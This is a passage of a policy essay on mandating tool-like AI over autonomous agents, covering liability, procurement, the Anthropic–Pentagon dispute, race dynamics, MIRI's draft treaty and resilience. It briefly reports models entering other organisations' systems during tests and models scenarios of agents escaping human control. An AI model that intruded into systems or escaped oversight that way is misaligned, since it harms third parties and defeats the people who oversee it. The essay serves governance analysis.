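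In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive. It would have kept fault as the basis for liability, but helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume in some cases that a developer's carelessness had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive therefore depend mostly on the national laws of 27 countries.

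Where liability depends on fault, claimants usually have to show that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Andrew Selbst argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that AI makes this harder to show even when a person makes the final decision, because users often can't predict or recognise a system's errors. A doctor who follows a wrong but plausible suggestion may not have been careless. The developer of an AI agent can also argue that the steps the agent took were never specified by the developer.

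Human approval can also shift the blame from the developer to the customer. If the traveller confirms a booking for the wrong month, the developer of the approval assistant will point out that the traveller pressed the button. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Fault-based law may therefore favour a tool-like design even if customers don't read what they approve, because their approval protects the developer from claims whether or not it prevents accidents.

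### When the tool becomes the better choice

Suppose a company sells software that updates the computers of hospitals and power companies. The tool version proposes each update, and an engineer decides whether to install it. The agent version installs updates by itself. It earns the company €50 million more a year, because customers need fewer engineers. But each year the agent has some chance of installing a faulty update everywhere at once and causing €10 billion of damage. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the tool never does this.

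The amounts are invented, but the accident is realistic. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion.

The tool becomes the better choice when the expected cost of damages exceeds the agent's extra earnings, so

break-even chance = extra earnings per year / amount the company would pay after a disaster

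If the company had to pay for all the damage, the break-even chance of a disaster would be €50 million / €10 billion, or 0.5% a year. A company that expects a disaster more often than once in 200 years should sell the tool.

If the company's assets, including the value of its future profits, are worth only €1 billion, it can't lose more than that, so the break-even chance rises to 5%, or once in 20 years. At any risk between 0.5% and 5%, the agent is profitable for the company but costs society more than it earns. If the yearly chance is 2%, for example, the expected damage is €200 million a year, but the company expects to pay only €20 million of it and still gains €30 million on average.

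| Liability rule | Expected cost to the company for each 1% of yearly risk | Chance at which the tool becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, and the company can pay in full | €100 million | 0.5% |
| Strict liability, with assets of €1 billion | €10 million | 5% |
| Fault-based liability, with assets of €1 billion, if victims can prove fault in one case out of four | €2.5 million | 20% |
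| Strict liability, with compulsory insurance for the first €2 billion | €35 million | 1.4% |
| Strict liability, with compulsory insurance for the full €10 billion | €125 million | 0.4% |

In the two rows on insurance, the insurer charges 25% more than it expects to pay out.

Strict liability therefore has a large effect even on a company that can't pay in full, lowering the break-even chance in this example from 20% to 5%. Safe harbours have a smaller effect. If the tool had a 0.05% yearly chance of causing the same disaster, a company able to pay in full would expect to pay €5 million a year under strict liability and €1.25 million under the rules on fault. The safe harbour would save it €3.75 million a year, a small fraction of the €50 million it gives up by not selling the agent.

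The calculation also leaves out benefits that the company doesn't collect. If hospitals save another €200 million a year by using the agent, society gains even at a 2% risk, but a company that had to pay for all the harm would withdraw it. Economists' usual objection to strict liability for new technology is that developers would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. The company can raise its price to capture more of the savings, but that is harder when the benefits are spread widely, as in medical research.

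### Harms larger than the company

The largest developers are worth far more than €1 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion when it raised money in February 2026, many times the cost of a €10 billion accident. But most of that value is expected future profit, which could disappear after an accident, leaving victims with much less to collect.

The limit on assets therefore matters most for small companies and for very large disasters. Large companies could also put their riskiest agents in subsidiaries with few assets. The Future of Life Institute's model bill guards against this by extending liability to anyone who controls the developer's day-to-day decisions about its AI. Joint and several liability also makes more money available, but if ten companies worth €1 billion each were all responsible for a €1 trillion disaster, their combined assets would cover only 1% of it.

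Criminal penalties work differently, because a prison sentence doesn't depend on what the company owns. The personal liability in Aguirre's scheme is therefore more important than it may seem. But it applies only to gross negligence and wilful misconduct, so an executive who carefully documented the risks and released the agent anyway might have little to fear.

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims, including human extinction, which would leave no court to hear a case. Weil proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to make developers pay for these risks in advance whenever a smaller accident shows that they took them.

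Suppose a weakness in an agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a €1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of €100 million a year. The same weakness has a 20% chance each year of causing a smaller accident that does €100 million of damage. If courts added €500 million of punitive damages for each smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay an extra €100 million a year (20% × €500 million), which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

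The method works much less well when small accidents are rare. If the smaller accident has only a 1% chance of happening each year, the punitive damages would have to be €10 billion, a hundred times the compensation. Many developers couldn't pay that, and American courts would probably not allow it, because the US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation. Weil's online summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, names the limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as the two main failings of current American law.

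Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Developers might prevent the small accidents while leaving the larger risk in place. Weil concedes this danger in an online discussion and would allow punitive damages only where the best ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger one. In the example of the software updates, testing each update on a few machines first would do both. Training the agent to apologise quickly and restore the data might make small accidents cheaper without making a large one less likely.

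Compulsory insurance would deal with the limit on assets more directly. If the update company had to insure against the full €10 billion at a 2% risk, its premium would be €250 million a year, five times what it gains from the agent. It would pay this before any accident, so it couldn't avoid the cost by going bankrupt later. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the product. If an approval step cut the risk from 2% to 0.2%, the premium would fall to €25 million, and the company could decide whether the step was worth the lost speed.

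Weil's framework would require insurance, unlike Aguirre's scheme or the Future of Life Institute's bill. According to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026), the required coverage would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages would address uninsurable risks.

Insurers would find it hard to set a price. They can estimate how often houses burn down from decades of experience with millions of houses, but no agent has yet caused a €10 billion accident, and each new model behaves differently from the last. Copies of a model also share the same flaws, so an insurer that covered 1,000 customers of the same agent could face 1,000 claims on the same day. Insurers might refuse to offer cover at all, and if insurance were compulsory, their refusal would in effect ban the agent.

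The nuclear industry's insurance system offers a compromise. Each American operator must carry about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more than that, all operators contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion, and the law limits their liability to that total. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a reason to object when a rival released a reckless agent, because every developer would help pay for the damage. But the public would bear any losses above the limit, as it does now.

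Legal scholars disagree about how much to expect from liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that it should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replied that liability addresses the core problem directly. The example supports Weil for accidents that companies or insurers can pay for, since liability then encourages safer products without officials having to choose the design. It supports the gap-filling view for catastrophes that nobody could pay for, because the smaller accidents that punitive damages depend on may never happen.

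### What governments require of the AI they buy

A government that buys AI can require human control in the contract, without needing a definition of "tool" that works for the whole economy. For instance, a benefits office could require the system to wait for a named official's approval before it stops a payment. It could also require the supplier to plant faulty proposals to check that officials read them, though in practice governments ask for much less than this.

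A 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires US federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* describes this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The safeguards include training for the people who oversee the system, ways for them to intervene, and appeals for those affected, according to the National Law Review. An agency that can't adequately reduce the risks must stop using the system.

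These rules apply according to what a system is used for, regardless of its design. A program that only recommends which benefit claims to reject is high-impact, and so is an agent that rejects them itself. An agent that manages a government agency's own software might not be high-impact, no matter how independently it acts.

Later American rules deal mostly with other subjects. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 2026 to add terms on political neutrality to their contracts for language models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, then wrote a standard contract clause for AI. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes the March draft, which would have given the government a licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose". The agency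 pulled back from that licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers both chatbots and agentic systems and overrides any conflicting supplier terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government can suspend its use of a system at any time. Suppliers also have seven days to report any change that materially weakens a system's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. An agency that had bought an approval assistant would therefore probably hear about an update that let the assistant act without asking. But the terms that Will and Wiley describe don't require an agency to prefer an approval assistant when buying.

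Military rules come closer to requiring human control over a particular decision. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so a commander might exercise appropriate judgment by choosing the area, time and type of target, then letting the weapon select targets within those limits. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use.

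European public buyers can use model contract clauses that a group supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems follows the AI Act's rules on human oversight, so a well-designed agent can satisfy it. The clauses are voluntary, but a city that adopts them now gets their safeguards before the Act's postponed rules apply.

### When the buyer wants fewer limits

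A dispute in 2026 showed that a government can also use its purchasing power to remove limits on AI. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The contract prohibited using Anthropic's model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare is a tool-like restriction because it keeps a person in charge of the decision to kill.

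That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree.

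Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

Anthropic sued in two courts, under different laws. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that a 2018 law on supply chain security allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's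 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing.

Whatever the department's motive, a company that insisted on a human decision lost its contracts and a competitor gained one. The case doesn't prove that the department wanted to let Claude choose targets. Hegseth's stated objection was to a supplier having a "veto" over military decisions, and a department could hold that view while keeping people in charge through its own directive.

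Even the ruling in Anthropic's favour offers little protection to a supplier in this position. Judge Lin noted that nobody disputed the department's freedom to choose its AI supplier. A buyer that prefers fewer limits can buy from someone else without labelling the first supplier a security risk.

The court order also shows how weak a contractual limit can be. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its military usage policy and could not directly see how the department used the model. If a seller can't observe how a customer uses its model, a promise to keep a person in charge depends on the customer's own checks.

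### How much public buyers can move the market

No government publishes a reliable total for its AI purchases. American agencies planned to spend $1.8 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2026, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*, but that figure does not cover purchases of AI products.

The disputed contract gives a rough lower estimate of governments' share of the AI market. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, and the contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of that. An upper estimate comes from European public authorities, which spend about 14% of the EU's economic output on goods, services and construction. If governments bought AI in the same proportion as everything else, they would account for about a seventh of the market.

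Neither share would be enough in the travel market, where two companies have 1,000 customers each and a company that switches to the trip agent takes 600 of its rival's customers. Suppose public buyers will accept only the approval assistant, and one company has already switched to the agent. If the other company keeps selling the approval assistant, it gets every public customer but keeps only 400 of every 1,000 private customers. If it switches too, it keeps all of its private customers but gets no public ones.

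| Public share of customers | Customers if it keeps the approval assistant | Customers if it switches to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 416 | 990 |
| 14% | 624 | 860 |
| 23% | 768 | 770 |

Public buyers would need to make up about 23% of the market before the approval assistant became the better choice. If the competitiveness gap were smaller, with the agent winning over only 200 of each 1,000 customers, about 9% would be enough.

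A company can usually sell both tool-like AI and agents. Anthropic has already offered the government a special version of Claude. A supplier could build an approval assistant for public offices and a trip agent for everyone else. Public purchasing would then pay to develop a safer product without changing what most people use, though it could still help by keeping tool-like designs available and showing how well they work.

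A government can extend its influence beyond its own spending by controlling what its contractors use. In the Washington case, Anthropic presented evidence that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, far more than the Pentagon agreement was worth. A government that favoured tool-like AI could require contractors to use it for public work. It would probably need new legislation to extend that requirement to their other work, since Judge Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

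Private buyers could also join public ones by adopting a common standard. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (*THE Journal*, September 2026) describes the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that Microsoft published that month for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide its development work from 2027.

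A hospital, bank or insurer could copy these rules into its contracts and test whether a model follows them before paying for it. It could give the model a job that can't be done without breaking a rule and see whether the model stops. It could also interrupt the model halfway through a long task and check that nothing keeps running. Suppliers would then compete on test results that buyers can compare.

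A controllable agent would pass these tests, just as it would meet Tegmark's standards. A trip agent that stayed within its budget and stopped on command would satisfy both, so buyers who wanted a person to approve each purchase would have to add that requirement.

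## Would a mandate hold against rival companies and countries?

A government can test the AI it buys, but it doesn't control what companies sell to everyone else or what other countries build. If agents do more and earn more, everyone covered by a mandate will be under pressure to get around it. That pressure depends partly on whether people expect to stay in control of the agents.

### Two games

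Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to let companies build agents much more capable than today's or restrict them to building tools. In the first version of this game, people stay in control of the agents, which bring growth and military strength. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| | B keeps to tools | B builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to tools** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
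| **A builds agents** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by building agents. B is in the same position, so both build agents and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had kept to tools. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would gain from a treaty, but each would gain even more by secretly breaking it.

In the second version, each country's agents have a 20% chance of escaping human control, independently of the other country's. If any agents escape, both countries score −100 instead of their scores in the first table. The average scores are then:

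| | B keeps to tools | B builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to tools** | A 3, B 3 | A −19.2, B −16.8 |
| **A builds agents** | A −16.8, B −19.2 | A −34.7, B −34.7 |

A now does better by keeping to tools, whether or not B does the same. With these scores, keeping to tools becomes the better choice once the chance of escape passes about 1%, because a country that builds agents risks losing about 100 points to gain one.

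Tegmark believes the world is playing the second game. In *The Hopium Wars*, he calls it a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes, unlike an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser. His main reason is that companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, similarly argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home, then build a coalition to ban it globally.

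Supporters of a race usually picture something closer to the first game. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and thinks the survival of the free world is at stake. *Against racing to AGI* quotes him but questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. It also argues that cooperation and deterrence could bring most of the same benefits with much less danger.

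Amodei's position doesn't fit either table. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, he has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, far above the 1% at which restraint becomes the better choice in the example. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

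A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) explained how someone could hold both views. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance of a good outcome if your own company builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet. Suppose also that the chance would rise to 95% if everyone stopped, a figure added here for illustration. Stopping first would be worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else followed was above

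(80 − 60) / (95 − 60) = 57%

The dispute is therefore largely about whether a careful developer can stay in control of what it builds. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He would apparently accept much of Tegmark's conclusion if he accepted Tegmark's premise.

The second table also depends on the two countries' agents failing independently. If both countries use the same training methods, their agents may share flaws. In the extreme case, either both countries' agents escape or neither's do, so once B has built agents, A adds no risk by building its own. A would then average −18.4 if it built agents too and −19.2 if it held back. But if B held back, A would still do much better by holding back too. Each country's best move would be to copy the other, so restraint would last only while each could check that the other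 was also holding back.

This doesn't make restraint attractive for ordinary products. The trip agent is very unlikely to escape human control and destroy two countries, so companies and governments deciding whether to allow it are in the first game. Even if Tegmark is right about superintelligence, a mandate covering everyday agents would need outside enforcement.

### Ways around a national rule

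A developer can move abroad. If a British law forbade building trip agents, a company could build one there and sell it to British travellers online. A rule on sales deals with this better than a rule on development, because it can cover every seller in the market. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU.

A sales rule could therefore protect the approval assistant from foreign agents in the domestic market, but it wouldn't protect businesses that compete internationally. In the earlier example, a software company whose staff approved one step in ten would get 75 steps an hour from its agent. A foreign competitor that required no approvals would get 100 and could sell the finished software in both countries.

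To stop companies from developing agents abroad, a government needs control over something they can't easily get elsewhere, as the United States now has over advanced chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to send advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The rule is meant to stop China and other adversaries from using computing power in those countries, but similar licences could keep chips from a developer that moved there to avoid an American mandate.

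This control could weaken as China develops its own chips. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the best NVIDIA chips they are allowed to buy because they are trying to build their own, but he thinks they are probably many years behind.

Open-weight models offer an easier way around a national rule, because anyone can download, run and modify them. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap varies by skill. In October, Epoch AI estimated that it was six to seven months in cybersecurity.

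If the United States banned a new agent today, at the current pace anyone could download an open-weight model of similar ability by about March and add a scaffold to turn it into an agent. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. But a ban could still affect the market, because a travel company, for example, needs customers, advertising and a bank account, and regulators can find it through any of these. Open-weight models help hobbyists, criminals and foreign governments avoid the rule much more than they help established businesses.

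To close this gap, governments would need cooperation from the countries where developers publish these models. *The AI arms race has a new front*, by the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026), describes how some Chinese developers are already becoming more cautious. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, Zhipu reviewed the security of its GLM 5.3 model before releasing the weights in stages, and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed. These measures mostly address dangerous abilities and don't stop users from turning a model into an agent.

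An AI developer that obeys every rule on sales can also keep its best agents unreleased and use them for research, gaining an advantage over competitors that don't. Thorbecke writes that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. Enforcing a rule on internal use would require inspectors who can read logs, question staff and check whether people really direct the work.

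Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants a law requiring other leading developers to do the same. He also proposes that governments be able to block dangerous internal uses. For now, outside evaluators need companies' consent. They assess safety in general, but they could also check whether people approve each stage of AI research, as clause 6 of the British draft would require.

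Finally, customers can add autonomy themselves by approving everything automatically or by writing a scaffold. A company that runs the model on its own servers could detect some of this, for example by checking its logs for customers who approve hundreds of actions, each within a second of the request. A law could require the company to slow or suspend such accounts, but the company would have to monitor its customers' work closely, and many customers would object. If a customer runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer has no logs to check. The remaining checks are outside the software, such as a bank's confirmation of a payment.

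### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for preventing a race between countries is a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. The treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They argue that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the agreement elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

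| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and the developer may use only approved methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues' main prohibition starts at a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. It would have banned training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They chose a low limit because nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do, and because better algorithms will make models trained below the limit more capable.

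Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. Large data centres could stay where they are. Countries would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

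The limit on clusters would make large secret training runs very slow. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, but two years to perform 10^24. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. A slightly smaller data centre could still pass 10^24 operations in little more than a day, so the coalition would also need domestic police, sales records and whistleblowers to find smaller sites.

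The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, so governments could check compliance partly by interviewing them.

Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips, and those that broke it would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If these failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, which could include cyberattacks or even military strikes. The draft provides for disabling the chips of a country that keeps violating the agreement, which is another reason to gather chips in known places.

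Members would have to act quickly. A country that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in under three hours and reach 10^27 in about four months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries may have too little time to respond if the chips still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give those countries a decade or more of warning, but people would lose access to existing AI.

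The draft agreement would do little to favor tool-like AI over agents. People could keep using existing agents, and the agreement doesn't restrict prompts or other methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged. LawZero's Predictor would need an exemption if training it took more than 10^24 FLOP. Officials could grant exemptions for activities they considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The agreement would stop both tools and agents from improving much, so agents would keep whatever advantage they had when it began.

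The plan also depends on early adoption. Scher and colleagues thought it would be enough if governments adopted it in 2025. But they warned that once an existing model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Since Claude already leads part of Anthropic's AI research, governments may need stricter controls than those in the draft.

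### Where the politics stands

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though their summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

They met again in Shenzhen in November. In its account of the talks, China called for keeping AI "always under human control". Trump told reporters that both leaders wanted "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Like the Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons, that agreement wouldn't require a person to approve each attack.

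Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But Xi's position is vague, since "human control" could mean that a person approves every step or only that a person can switch the system off.

Some signs suggest that China is taking the risk seriously. According to Thorbecke, a policy framework that Beijing released in September explicitly includes loss of control, and officials have announced plans for a law covering the full life cycle of AI. She argues that the Communist Party has little reason to allow autonomous machines that could threaten its own power. If she is right, China's leaders may see the pursuit of uncontrolled AI as a suicide race without sharing Tegmark's fears about extinction. But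 safety practices are starting from a low level. She cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, which found that developers had published safety reports for only 3.6%.

Anthropic has offered a small test of what one company can do alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

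The AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the estimate is probably slightly low. Anthropic can continue its research during the delay and use the improved methods when training begins.

Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland's group expects that continuing this as AI progress speeds up would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would delay it by about two months. The group's forecasting model has wide uncertainty, but the comparison is plausible because a waiting period directly limits the use of AI to build better AI.

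Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. This strategy suits the version of the game in which each side does best by copying the other. The United States would need a large enough lead to wait for China's answer, and Amodei estimates the lead at 6 to 12 months, which doesn't leave much time to negotiate and verify a treaty.

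### Technologies that governments have held back

Advocates often point out that governments have restricted profitable technologies before. The most successful example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Companies had used these chemicals widely in refrigerators, aerosols and foam.

Restraint was worthwhile even for a country acting alone. American officials estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits even if no other country took part, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Most of the benefits would come from preventing skin cancer. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so they risked losing customers.

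Agents differ from these chemicals because they have no equally good substitute. A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, but a traveller has more work to do with the approval assistant than with the trip agent. Companies and countries would therefore be tempted to cheat for as long as agents remained more competitive.

Cheating on the Montreal Protocol is also easier to detect, because the banned chemicals escape into air that anyone can sample. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Satellites can detect the heat from a large data centre, but not whether a person is approving the actions of the AI agents running there.

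Human reproductive cloning, which Tegmark has compared to AGI, shows that restraint can last without a binding global treaty. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and a team in Shanghai announced in 2018 that it had cloned monkeys by a similar method. Dozens of countries forbid cloning people. The United States has no federal ban, but there has been no confirmed birth of a cloned human there or anywhere else.

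But few people want a cloned child, the procedure usually fails, and a country that allowed it would gain little wealth or military power. AI agents already have many paying customers, and governments want them for defence. The cloning example supports a ban on something that most people find repugnant and few would buy. Uncontrollable superintelligence might fit that description, but an agent that arranges trips doesn't.

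Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in military importance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea left and built its own. Scher and colleagues consider even one uncontrolled superintelligence comparable to a large nuclear war, so a treaty with a similar record would not be good enough for them.

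A mandate covering ordinary agents could still work despite much more cheating. If illegal agents handled 5% of travel bookings, companies selling approval assistants would still have most of the market. Enforcement could therefore be much lighter than MIRI proposes, but it would have to cover many more companies and customers.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against drastic restrictions on AI. They agree that AI should remain a tool under human control, but think this is possible without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades because businesses adopt new methods slowly. As AI improves, they expect more of people's work to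 consist of controlling it.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments reduce their uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient, so that it can withstand accidents and attacks and recover from them. They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures meant to control superintelligence will make matters much worse. The likely harms would then be familiar, such as inequality. Strict licensing could add to inequality if only a few large companies could afford a licence.

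Resilience also largely avoids the incentive problem, and it doesn't depend on inspecting foreign data centres. A hospital that keeps offline backups is safer whatever its competitors or other countries do, and a government that pays for better disease surveillance gains even if no one else follows.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, take far fewer resources to carry out than to defend against. Even where defenders could eventually win, they may need years to protect every important computer system, and attackers need to find only one weakness in that time. A superintelligence might also invent dangers that nobody had prepared for. Resilience depends on surviving the first failure and learning from it, and Scher and colleagues think humanity might not survive a first failure involving superintelligence.

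Events since 2025 partly support both sides. The large difference Naam found between benchmarks and real work fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that better AI methods take time to become useful in practice. But AI companies can use new models in their own research immediately. The faster progress METR found at Anthropic suggests that slow adoption elsewhere may not hold back the most capable systems.

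Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case on agents that book travel or update office software, since people can usually repair the damage from a mistake and learn from it. Their case is weaker for agents that automate AI research, where a mistake might be much harder to reverse. A government could prepare for accidents with ordinary agents while restricting automated AI research, but the restriction would last only if other countries adopted it too.

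## What follows for safety research that expected its designs to compete?

Researchers who designed bounded or compositional systems mostly hoped that an international restriction would be unnecessary. They expected people to choose the safer design because it worked well enough, or to switch to it after early accidents showed why they should. Agents have since become more competitive than systems that wait for approval, and each group has had to decide what to do with its design.

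### What five research programmes assumed

Drexler was the most confident that such designs would compete, writing in 2019 that "practical incentives for developing AGI agents appear surprisingly weak". He argued that customers want particular services, such as translation or spacecraft design, and that no single service needs every ability. A company that had automated AI development could build each service as demand appeared. Drexler still expected somebody to build AGI "unless actively prevented", partly because advanced services would make AGI easier to build.

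As Drexler predicted, AI now does a growing share of AI research, but companies use general agents for it. A general model can do the work of many specialised parts, so developers have less reason to build those parts. Drexler's 2023 restatement, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, applies the services model to language models and still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

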